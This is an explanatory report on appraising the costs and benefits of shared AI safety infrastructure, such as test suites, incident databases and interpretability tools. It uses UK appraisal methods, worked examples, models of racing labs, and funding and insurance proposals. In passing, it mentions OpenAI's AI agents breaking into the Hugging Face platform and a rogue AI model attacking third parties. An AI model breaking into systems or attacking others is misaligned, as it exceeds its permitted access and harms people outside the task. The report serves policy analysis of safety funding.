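# Cost-benefit appraisal of shared AI safety infrastructure

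## What is being appraised, and how cost-benefit appraisal works

Shared AI safety infrastructure consists of tools, data and services for AI safety that many organisations can use at once. It includes test suites for AI models, databases of accidents and near-accidents, and software for studying what happens inside a model. A company that pays for this infrastructure alone gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals and the public benefit too. Governments face the same problem with flood defences and railway signals, and they deal with it through appraisal, in which officials estimate an investment's costs, benefits and risks for society as a whole before approving it.

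An evaluation suite is a set of tests, with the software to run them, that measures what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it will help a user make a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 to assess advanced models, writes its own suites. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. They add that the institute cannot compel companies to hand over their models and depends on goodwill. Anyone appraising a public test suite therefore also has to make an assumption about access to the models.

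An incident database collects records of harm so that others can learn from them. The public AI Incident Database does this for deployed AI systems, largely from press reports. Interpretability tools let researchers trace how a model's internal computations produce its output. With the open-source library TransformerLens, for example, they can record the intermediate numbers inside a language model, change some of them and see how the text changes.

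### Public goods and externalities

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay. Oil meets both conditions, so it is a private good. Ocean fish can run out but are hard to fence off, so they are a common good. An academic journal is a club good because its publisher can charge every reader, but one person's reading leaves no less for others. With a public good, such as a stable climate, one person's use leaves no less for others, and people who do not pay cannot easily be excluded. Markets supply too little of a public good because the supplier has no way to collect payment.

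An externality is a gain or loss that a transaction brings to someone other than the buyer and the seller. Pollution is a common example of a loss, and education of a gain. Externalities and public goods overlap, but a tool can have large externalities without being a public good. For example, a developer that keeps its tests secret may still spare strangers some harm by catching a fault before release. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the appraisal manual that British departments must follow for significant spending, lists public goods, externalities and co-ordination failures as separate market failures.

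*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, examines how far AI safety fits this scheme and distinguishes three layers. The technical layer covers the safety and reliability of AI systems themselves, along with open-source evaluation tools and testing frameworks. These tools and frameworks lose no value as they spread, but unlike clean air, they have to be maintained. The knowledge layer covers scientific understanding and the ability to govern AI, which gain value as more people take part, though the expertise is concentrated in a few places. The institutional layer covers governance frameworks, best practice and protocols for responding to incidents. Evaluation suites and interpretability software belong to the technical layer. An incident database is harder to classify because its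 records are knowledge, but their supply depends on institutions that get people to report incidents.

The paper also distinguishes the good itself, which is safe and controllable AI, from the tools that help to provide it. An appraiser needs this distinction because a test suite has no safety benefit until a developer changes something after a failed test.

Blomquist and colleagues argue that how much a single funder can achieve depends on how contributions combine. Some parts of AI safety need cumulative work by many parties, and their example is a common standard for safety assessment. Basic monitoring is only as good as its weakest link, since an unsafe system built in one country can do damage in others. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) would need to happen only once for everyone to be able to use it. A single government might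 therefore reasonably pay for the breakthrough, but it cannot buy good monitoring in every other country.

They have several doubts about calling AI safety a public good. Many of the tools are excludable in practice, through patents, trade secrets or a state's wish to keep an advantage, and the computing power and talent behind them are rivalrous. Excludability is probably the easiest doubt to answer for infrastructure that a government pays for, because the government can insist on an open licence. Another doubt is that people can now demand action from the leading developers and states, and calling safety a public good may relieve those leaders of responsibility. Firms might also invest less if others expected them to bear the development costs and then share the results.

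The most awkward doubt concerns what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes models safer often also makes them more capable. Better interpretability, for example, might improve oversight while also enabling riskier applications. Yet their recommendations list interpretability tools among the work that can be "credibly separated" from capability advances, and the paper does not resolve this inconsistency. It matters for appraisal because any harm from added capability has to be counted against the benefits.

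### The four steps of an appraisal

The UK government divides an appraisal into rationale and objectives, a longlist of options, a shortlist, and the choice of a preferred option.

In the rationale, officials explain why businesses, households and charities cannot achieve the outcome themselves. They set out a theory of change, the chain of causes by which money produces an output (a working test suite) and the output leads to an outcome (fewer dangerous releases). They also describe business as usual, which is what would happen without the investment. Some activity would usually continue. Developers would keep writing their own tests, for example, and an analyst who is too pessimistic about business as usual makes public spending look better than it is. Only the part of an effect that would not have happened anyway, its additionality, counts in the proposal's favour.

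The recommended way to build the longlist is to vary scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding in turn. For an evaluation suite, that means asking which hazards the tests should cover, whether to write new software or extend what exists, who should run it, whether to start with a pilot, and who pays. About five options go forward: business as usual, a bare minimum that just meets the objectives, a favoured option, and a more and a less ambitious version of it. Officials are often tempted to skip the longlist and go straight to detailed sums, which could mean missing a good alternative to a new suite. For example, a rule requiring developers to share tests they already have might deliver much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost.

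Analysts estimate costs and benefits in detail at the shortlist stage. They remove general inflation and discount later years, on the principle that people prefer benefits sooner and costs later. The British rate is 3.5 per cent a year for the first thirty years, so a benefit of £1,000 in year five has a present value of £842. The rate for effects on life and health is 1.5 per cent. Analysts appraise roads and railways over sixty years, but the standard period for proposals outside the listed categories is ten years, which would presumably apply to software. They must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency of appraisals to understate costs and overstate benefits.

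Finally, officials choose the option that offers the best value for money. They rank the shortlisted options by their summary measures and then weigh what the measures leave out, such as risk, effects that nobody could price, and who gains and who pays.

### The summary measures, and one example

Net present social value is benefits to society minus costs to society, with later years discounted. The benefit-cost ratio is discounted benefits divided by discounted costs. A switching value is the value a key assumption must reach for the recommendation to change.

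Suppose a hypothetical evaluation suite costs £10 million to build and run. It is worth £3 million to each of the five AI developers, or labs, and £20 million in total to people outside the industry. All amounts are present values.

| Whose gains count | Benefits (£m) | Cost (£m) | Net value (£m) | Benefits ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab that pays alone | 3 | 10 | −7 | 0.3 |
| The five labs together | 15 | 10 | +5 | 1.5 |
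| Society | 35 | 10 | +25 | 3.5 |

No lab will build the suite alone, because £32 million of the £35 million in benefits would go to others. Four competitors would receive £12 million and outsiders £20 million. The lab that pays would capture neither amount, but the two need different remedies.

The competitors are few and know one another. If each of the five pays £2 million, each ends up £1 million ahead. The obstacle is that each would do better still if the others paid. Four labs can cover the cost at £2.5 million apiece and gain £0.5 million each, while the fifth pays nothing and gains the full £3 million. With only three payers, each would have to pay £3.3 million, more than the suite is worth to them, and the deal would collapse. A government might fix this failure to co-ordinate at little cost by convening the labs, imposing a levy or letting the labs restrict the software to members.

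Outsiders cannot practically join such a deal, because there are too many of them and most will never know that the suite exists. But in this example their £20 million does not affect whether the suite gets built, because once the labs co-ordinate, they build it for their own benefit. A ratio of 3.5 therefore does not prove that public money is needed. The ratio is measured against a business-as-usual case with no suite, and if the labs would have struck a bargain anyway, a public grant of £10 million has no additionality.

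If the suite is instead worth only £1 million to each lab, the five together would gain £5 million and spend £10 million, so they would not build it even if they co-operated perfectly. Society would gain £25 million for the same £10 million, a net benefit of £15 million and a benefit-cost ratio of 2.5. In this case the obstacle is that benefits fall outside the industry, so a forum for labs would not help, and somebody would have to pay on the outsiders' behalf.

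The same thing can happen with additions to a suite that the labs are willing to fund. Suppose they have agreed on the original £10 million version, and are then offered an extra set of tests that costs £4 million and is worth £0.5 million to each lab and £6 million to outsiders. Together the labs would lose £1.5 million on the extra tests, so they would leave them out, although society would gain £4.5 million. An industry consortium may therefore build a suite that is too small, leaving out the tests that matter most to the public and least to its members.

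The benefit to outsiders is in practice the hardest figure to estimate, and switching values show how much the result depends on it. In the original example, this benefit could fall from £20 million to zero and society would still come out £5 million ahead. Where the labs gain only £1 million each, it must be at least £5 million for society to break even. An analyst who could never defend an estimate of £20 million may well be able to defend the claim that the benefit exceeds £5 million.

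The ratio depends on whether the analyst treats a harm as a reduction in benefits or as a cost, but the net value does not. Suppose the original suite also does £5 million of harm by helping someone build a dangerous model. Net value drops to £20 million either way, but the ratio is 3.0 if the analyst subtracts the harm from the benefits and about 2.3 if the analyst adds it to the costs. The UK government asks officials to explain such choices. It also forbids them to reject a proposal merely because its ratio falls below some threshold, and even a ratio under one may be acceptable where large benefits have no price.

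In a British appraisal, social value means value to UK residents, which creates a further problem for anything global. Suppose one of the five labs is British and a fifth of the outsiders' gain goes to people in Britain. The Treasury would count benefits of £3 million and £4 million against a cost of £10 million and find a net loss of £3 million. Four similar countries would each reach the same answer, and none would pay for a suite worth £25 million net to all five together. The governments would then face the same co-ordination problem as the labs. This scenario is plausible, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like the UK's institute.

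### When benefits have no price

Analysts use cost-effectiveness analysis instead of cost-benefit analysis when they cannot express the main benefits in money, or when the options are different ways of delivering the same output. They then value only the costs in money. If two test suites would run the same tests on the same models, analysts prefer the cheaper one. If one design covers 200 models for £10 million and another covers 120 for £5 million, the smaller design covers more models per pound, and officials must judge whether another 80 models are worth another £5 million. The analysis cannot show whether either suite is worth its cost.

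The UK government gives effects on national security as an example of what analysts generally cannot price, which suggests that much of the benefit of AI safety would also go unpriced. Analysts can still use a switching value, which means working out how much the unpriced benefit would have to be worth for the net value to exceed zero, and then saying whether that is likely.

A railway to a new town needs stations, track and signalling. Under the guidance, officials should not credit the signalling with any of the line's benefits, because signals are worth nothing without trains. They make the case for the railway on the programme as a whole, and appraise the signalling only to compare ways of providing it. Much safety infrastructure looks similar. An interpretability library, for example, does little without trained researchers to use it and a developer willing to act on what they find.

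### What has been published so far

No one appears to have published a full appraisal of an evaluation suite, an incident database or an interpretability tool by these methods. The nearest work is American. RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, a topic page, lists an October 2025 report on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Another study used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research and development on trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions, according to the summary on a debating site, Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). Break-even analysis searches for switching values, so it is close to the British method. However, the study covers a whole research programme,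 and a verdict on the programme does not carry over to any single tool within it.

Other sources each cover one part of the problem. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that the slow pace of AI assurance is a market failure, and that philanthropy has been too small to fix it but federal money could. ARI gives a rationale for spending but does not carry out the later steps of an appraisal. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, summarises a paper in which the economist Charles Jones applies cost-benefit analysis to total US spending on AI safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether extra computing power for safety research should be diverted from serving customers or from capability research. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the US government to have severe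 AI risks priced, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks.

Some cost-effectiveness estimates also cover workshops, prizes and competitions meant to draw researchers into AI safety. They measure results in quality-adjusted years of research per million dollars. This unit can be used to compare a prize with a workshop, but it doesn't measure how much harm a year of research prevents.

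## Showing that firms would not fund it anyway

A grant has no additionality if someone else would have paid for the same work. Officials therefore have to work out what companies, donors and insurers would do if ministers turned the proposal down, and what public bodies would do with their existing budgets. Economists use the term "deadweight" for results that would have happened without the grant. If the labs were going to build a test suite next year anyway, a grant this year makes it available twelve months earlier, and every benefit after those twelve months is deadweight.

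But if an analyst counts on private-sector plans that are never carried out, a useful proposal will look pointless. The UK government asks analysts to set out the full costs and benefits of business as usual instead of setting them to zero, which at least lets readers see how much private activity the analyst has assumed.

In AI safety, that activity changes from month to month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working on a standards body modelled on the self-regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies want to run it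 without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. An analyst writing in August 2026 would not have known about either plan. Neither is complete, so business as usual should include both as likely, not certain. The audits could also raise what the labs will pay for a shared test suite, because auditors need tests to run.

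### Why a model provider may underinvest

Suppose several competing travel agencies put the same language model behind their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the model provider's does not. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this example to work out who in such a market pays for safety. The provider can pay for extra safety training, which helps every agency. An agency can pay for its own, which helps only that agency but suits its task better. Events run in a fixed order:

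1. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone looks ahead to the later stages, so Tsoy solves the game from the end backwards. What matters in the fourth stage is each firm's cost per unit of output:

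*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider has paid for, and *k* is the amount the firm has added. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, scales down the provider's data because that data fits the firm's task less well. The cost *a* would remain even with perfect training, *b* measures how expensive errors are, and β measures how fast errors fall as data accumulates.

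In the third stage, each firm adds safety data until another item would cost more than it saves. Each firm therefore has a fixed target for total safety data. It tops up the provider's data to reach that target, and adds nothing if the provider's data already exceeds it.

Competition raises the amount of safety data each firm aims for. A firm that makes fewer costly errors can take sales from its rivals, so part of its extra profit is profit they lose. The firm counts that part as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from it. In Tsoy's formulas, a fall in cost is worth (2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much to a single firm as to the industry, where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and a γ of one half, the factor is 2.3. If β is 1, each firm then aims for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would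 maximise the industry's profit.

That can still be too little for everyone else. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus consumers' gains. In the same example, five firms fall about 3 per cent short of that level, seven reach it, and eight or more exceed it. But Tsoy's main measure of market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so even eight firms might be doing too little for society.

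The provider is in a weaker position because it pays for safety before anyone has agreed a fee. The two sides then split whatever the safer model is worth, with the money already spent. A provider with half the bargaining power therefore bears the whole cost of extra safety data but collects only half of the gain. If it charges a flat subscription, ρ is one half and the firms are still topping up, it buys only a quarter of the amount of data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain collectively by paying the provider to do more, but they don't, because each one bargains separately over its own fee.

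A shortfall is likely but not certain, because the provider's return grows with the number of firms it serves. If it serves enough firms, the provider may supply so much that they add nothing themselves. If it also has strong bargaining power and the firms compete fiercely, it can supply more than is best for the industry.

For an appraiser, firms' topping-up matters more than the shortfall. Suppose each of five agencies wants 100 units of useful safety data, the provider supplies 40, and each agency adds 60. If a public grant raises the provider's supply to 60, each agency cuts its own contribution to 40, and travellers get as much bad advice as before. An analyst can count each agency's saving on 20 units as a benefit, but accidents fall only once the common supply passes 100. Tsoy's equivalent result for subsidies is that subsidising firms raises total safety while they still pay for some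 themselves, but subsidising the provider raises it only after they have stopped. A regulator could recover part of the provider's subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit, which would again reduce the amount needed from general taxation.

Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that more training data predictably reduces, and excludes catastrophic risk. The results on competition cannot simply be applied to catastrophes, because firms in the model invest in safety only to avoid costs they would bear themselves. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* contrasts AI with ordinary consumer goods. A faulty consumer product usually hurts its buyer, so manufacturers willingly pay for rigorous tests. A rogue AI model might attack a company that is neither its developer nor its user, and no customer would have paid extra to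 prevent that.

### Racing labs and a shared hazard

The economist Li Gan models the catastrophic case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Three labs pass through a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it.

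Delay helps in this model because safety research continues, so researchers know more when each dangerous level of capability arrives. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period) for labs to accept it. Three labs under a common rule would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 per cent, which just covers the cost of waiting for their money. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and this triples the required reduction to 0.75 per cent. The fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, so a racing lab refuses any delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3 per cent a month.

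| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months are an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75 per cent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the share for research at 50 per cent, then chose how strongly speed affects the prize so that racing labs would settle on that share. The size of the prize, the discount rate and a doubling of computing power every six months are assumptions too. Only the 69 months are calculated, and they depend on these inputs. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84. If it lasts less than about 13 months, labs would not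 choose a 50 per cent share however strongly they competed for the prize. The comparison therefore illustrates how large the effect could be. The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, and a milder version that delayed arrival by at most a year would still leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The share of the damage attributed to the hazard externality depends on which cause the analyst removes first. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, leaving little to attribute to the externality. But if each lab first counts the full hazard it creates, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the externality accounts for slightly more than half of the gap on average across the two orders.

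A grant can pay for the safety work that each lab undervalues, but it does not change the prize for winning the race. In Gan's model, racing labs respond to more productive safety research by putting more into capability research, which offsets part of the benefit. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, say because of better shared tools, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 per cent once the labs responded. An appraisal that ignored this response would overstate the reduction in risk by about a third.

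Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 behind the new audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model the labs race as before, though audits can still lower the risk if they lead to more safety work. One lab adopting the slow pace alone does not help much either. Its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

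Gan's model holds each lab's spending on safety fixed, so it does not test whether labs underpay for shared tools. It is still reasonable to infer that they do, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates has the same reason to ignore most of a shared tool's value. Even the common rule maximises only the three labs' joint payoff, which leaves out everyone else's losses in a catastrophe.

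### Who pays now

The labs jointly fund safety research through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association that manages it, will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that more than 100 proposals competed for the December 2025 round. This suggests that researchers want more money than the fund can offer, though many of the proposals may have been weak.

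Governments, companies and donors jointly pay for the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at over £27 million, for about 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, so counting the whole fund as government spending would overstate what taxpayers contribute. OpenAI, which gives the amount as $7.5 million, says it contributed because no single organisation can ensure that very advanced AI is safe and beneficial, which is close to an economist's argument for public goods.

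The Alignment Project may not be a lasting source of funding. The press release promised a second round that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely in 2026. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. The work of its more than 100 technical staff also belongs in business as usual, because the government would pay for it whether or not ministers approved a new suite.

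Philanthropy may be the largest outside payer and is the hardest to forecast. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift, that grant is about as large as the Alignment Project. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but this projection covers all charitable causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Stan points out that money for independent scrutiny of the labs will then rise and fall with the labs' valuations. An appraiser could prepare two business-as-usual scenarios, one in which the listings succeed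 and one in which they fail.

An appraisal of a particular tool cannot use these totals directly. The funds mostly support research projects with an end date, while a test suite or database needs upkeep for years, and benchmarks are especially prone to neglect. Some grant recipients would have done safety work elsewhere, so not every new grant adds a researcher. The relevant figure is the part of each fund that would have reached the tool, which is probably small.

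Insurers could also pay, since they profit when accidents fall. LawAI notes that property insurers paid for standards and certification when electricity brought new hazards. But *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI, so for now an analyst should assume little funding from them unless policy changes.

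### An evaluation clearinghouse

Two proposals from September 2026 would make the industry pay collectively. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest on tests by the developers themselves or by contractors they chose. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opt in would pay fees, which the clearinghouse would use to support auditing firms, including new entrants. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to developers, so that an auditor could not win business by being lenient.

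Industry money has supported independent inspection before. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* cites the first TÜV, a German association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers. The usual objection is that auditors go easy on whoever pays them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry-funded evaluators with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. This objection is stronger against the labs' own planned standards body than against the clearinghouse, where a developer cannot choose its auditor. But because the clearinghouse is opt-in, it might lose members if it assigned strict auditors.

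The five labs would not build the hypothetical £10 million test suite when it was worth only £1 million to each of them, even though society stood to gain £15 million. If a clearinghouse used the suite in its audits and gave each member a certificate worth another £1 million in customers' trust, each lab would gain £2 million from membership, just enough to justify a £2 million fee. Five such fees would cover the suite, so it would go ahead without the grant and the grant's additionality would fall to zero.

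The arrangement is fragile because it is voluntary. If one lab stays out, the other four each have to pay £2.5 million for something worth £2 million to them, so they leave too. The government might then contribute the missing £2 million, compensate the labs that join first, or make membership compulsory by law. Any of these would cost taxpayers much less than building the suite. The government would still have to pay for overseeing the auditors if the fees did not cover it.

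### A mutual insurer

A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so when one member causes a large loss, the others help pay for it. Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, it encouraged people to build in brick, spread methods of fire prevention and improved firefighters' equipment. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) and co-authors Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose a mutual for the leading AI companies that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool their safety research. They do not expect lawsuits to achieve this, because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

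Pooling would weaken the hazard externality, because a lab that helps pay for its rivals' accidents has a reason to fund tools that prevent them. It would also make the labs bear some of the outsiders' losses. In the same example, the suite prevents £20 million of harm to outsiders. If the mutual would have had to compensate a quarter of that harm, the suite saves its members £5 million in claims. Together with the £5 million they gain directly, that equals the suite's £10 million cost. If the share were any higher, the labs would gain by building the suite themselves, and the £15 million net benefit that justified a public grant would become deadweight.

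Insurers would also want some shared infrastructure for their own purposes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how to insure AI agents, lists incident data, catastrophe models, standards and monitoring among the things insurers need before they can cover such risks at scale. If insurers built all this, a publicly funded incident database would have to offer something theirs did not.

Companies would still give little weight to the largest losses, because damages beyond what they could ever pay barely affect their decisions. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. A proposal in Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that exceed one firm's means, raising the limit on what can be paid to the means of the whole industry. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, accepts that a limit exists and proposes three layers: compulsory private liability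 insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federally backed reinsurance for extreme events. Under such a scheme, the case for public money would be strongest for tools aimed at catastrophes, since the labs and their insurers would already have reason to pay for preventing ordinary accidents.

Neither the clearinghouse nor the mutual exists yet, so an analyst has to judge how likely each is to be set up. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a mutual would form and build the suite as soon as the government could, the expected net benefit of the grant falls from £15 million to £9 million. If the mutual would build it three years later, the grant still provides the benefit of having the suite during those three years.

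Firms that pool their research may also not want to give academics, or rivals who stayed out, a tool that members paid for. The tool would then be a club good. The government could still have a reason to pay for opening it to others, which would probably cost far less than building a second one.

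## Counting benefits beyond the direct users

Promoters of a new railway usually claim that it will bring jobs, offices and housing as well as save passengers time. A promoter of a shared test suite could similarly claim that it will build public trust in AI or expand the assurance industry (the firms that test and audit AI systems). Britain's Department for Transport has a strict method for deciding which claims of this kind to count. The main document is *TAG Unit A2.1 Wider Economic Impacts Appraisal* (2026), part of the department's Transport Analysis Guidance (TAG).

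Officials start by assuming that the direct benefits are the whole benefit. Suppose a faster rail line saves a furniture maker £1,000 a year in travel. Competition may force the firm to pass that saving on to its customers through lower prices, and the customers may then pay it to their landlords in higher rents. This is the same £1,000 each time, so it should be counted only once. The firm might also hire a carpenter from a similar job at a similar wage, but its extra output would then be offset by the other firm's lost output. As long as the markets for furniture, housing and labour work well, the travel saving accounts for the whole benefit.

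A wider benefit arises only where one of those other markets works badly. Tax on wages is a simple example. Suppose a faster train persuades someone to take a job in which they produce £30,000 a year. They cannot gain more than the value of the faster journey, because otherwise they would have taken the job already. But they based the decision on take-home pay, which excludes the tax the government collects. The department puts this tax at 40 per cent of the extra output. It therefore adds £12,000 to the direct benefits and leaves out the other £18,000, which the worker's lost free time and travel costs roughly offset.

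### Naming the market failure

The department lists the market failures it recognises and the evidence that would show each one. For example, a few dominant firms may hold back supply to keep prices high. A promoter can support this claim by showing that new firms struggle to enter the market, and analysts then add an extra benefit equal to 13.4 per cent of business travellers' direct benefits. Property developers who would all gain from a better road may each wait for the others to pay for it. The department has no standard method for valuing the developers' problem, which closely resembles the labs' problem in funding a test suite.

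Before calculating anything, the promoter has to write an economic narrative that lists the expected effects, including the bad ones, and explains from theory and local evidence why each should happen. For any effect the promoter wants to add to the direct benefits, the narrative also has to identify the market failure responsible. Finally, the promoter has to justify how much analysis to do, since a complicated model may cost more than the resulting improvement in the decision is worth.

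If the hypothetical £10 million test suite gives the five labs £15 million in gains because they no longer each write the same tests, that is a direct benefit. The £20 million gain to outsiders is avoided harm, which also counts, but it is not a wider benefit in the transport sense because the department values accidents, noise and air pollution separately from effects on other markets. To add anything to the £35 million, the promoter would have to name a market that works badly in the narrative and explain how the suite would improve the outcome.

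The narrative also has to cover other measures that the benefits depend on. The benefits of a railway may depend on planning permission for new offices, and those of a public test suite depend on access to the labs' models. The Department for Transport asks analysts to leave such measures out of the central estimate unless they would happen anyway, and to test them in a separate scenario. Suppose the suite is worth £25 million net if a law guarantees access, but loses £4 million if the labs refuse it. The central estimate is then a loss of £4 million. If the law has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the expected net value is £4.7 million, and the suite breaks even at a chance of about 14 per cent. When testing the scenario with the law, the analyst has to assume the law is in place both with and without the suite, to avoid crediting the suite with anything the law would achieve alone.

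### Displacement, and where safety researchers come from

By default, the department assumes 100 per cent displacement of jobs. If 300 jobs appear beside a new station, officials assume that 300 have disappeared elsewhere in the country. A promoter who disagrees has to provide credible evidence that the scheme increases national supply, for instance by bringing people without jobs into work. The department also assumes full employment, so it offers no method for counting construction jobs or the further jobs that builders' spending might support.

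The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) describes how displacement happens. New investment raises the demand for workers, which pushes up wages until other firms let some staff go. Local services can also lose customers directly, as when one restaurant opens and another closes.

Few people have the skills to build a good safety test, so displacement could be severe in AI safety. Suppose £4 million of the suite's £10 million budget pays 20 researchers for two years. Some would probably leave other safety teams to join. Even if the project hires only from outside the field, it may push up pay and make it harder for those teams to recruit.

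In most trades the salary bill already covers this loss, because a worker's pay roughly matches the value of what they would otherwise produce. This is probably not true of safety researchers, whose work also benefits people who do not pay for it. If each £1 of safety salaries produces £2.50 of benefit, the 20 researchers would have produced £10 million of benefit elsewhere. The budget covers only £4 million of this, so the suite's net value falls from £25 million to £19 million. If only half the researchers come from other safety work, and the rest from jobs where pay matches value, the net value is £22 million.

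The same reasoning can favour the suite. The labs' £15 million saving includes the time of engineers who no longer write duplicate tests. If those engineers move to other safety work, their salaries understate what society gains. An appraiser therefore needs to know where the suite's staff would come from and what the labs would do with the staff it frees. A promoter could challenge the default assumption with evidence that a training scheme had brought in people who would otherwise have worked outside safety.

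### Keeping firm benefits apart from speculative ones

Transport analysts report benefits at three levels, according to how well established the methods are.

| Level | Benefit-cost ratio | Transport benefits | Possible equivalent for a test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Travellers' savings, assuming that homes and firms stay where they are | Labs' savings on duplicate tests |
| 2 | Adjusted | Closer links between existing firms, tax from new workers, extra output where competition is weak | Extra tax and output, if analysts could estimate them |
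| 3 | Indicative, if the estimate meets certain criteria | Gains from new buildings and from jobs that move | A new cluster of assurance firms |

Every appraisal starts at level 1, and a small scheme can stop at level 1 or 2 without being at a disadvantage. Level 3 depends on forecasts of where people will build and work, and the Department for Transport admits that there is little evidence to validate them. According to the department's review, the review panel also considers that estimates of how private investors will respond "may be highly speculative", and that the authority paying for a scheme may lack the expertise to judge its consultants' figures. A ministry would probably have the same difficulty judging a forecast of AI investment.

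Suppose the suite's promoter adds £2 million for weak competition and £30 million for faster adoption of AI to the original £35 million of benefits. The initial ratio, which includes harm to outsiders just as transport ratios include accidents, is 3.5. Adding the £2 million gives an adjusted ratio of 3.7, and adding the £30 million as well gives an indicative ratio of 6.7. A minister who saw only the indicative ratio would not know that nearly half of it came from a forecast about adoption.

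### The productivity formula

The largest wider benefit of a transport scheme usually comes from bringing firms closer together, which economists call agglomeration. Firms in a dense city can share suppliers, find staff who suit them and learn from one another. A bank that moves to the City of London makes other firms there more productive, but it has no reason to count their gain when it decides where to locate. Their gain is an externality, so travellers' savings do not include it. A faster rail line can have a similar effect without anyone moving, because firms can reach one another more easily.

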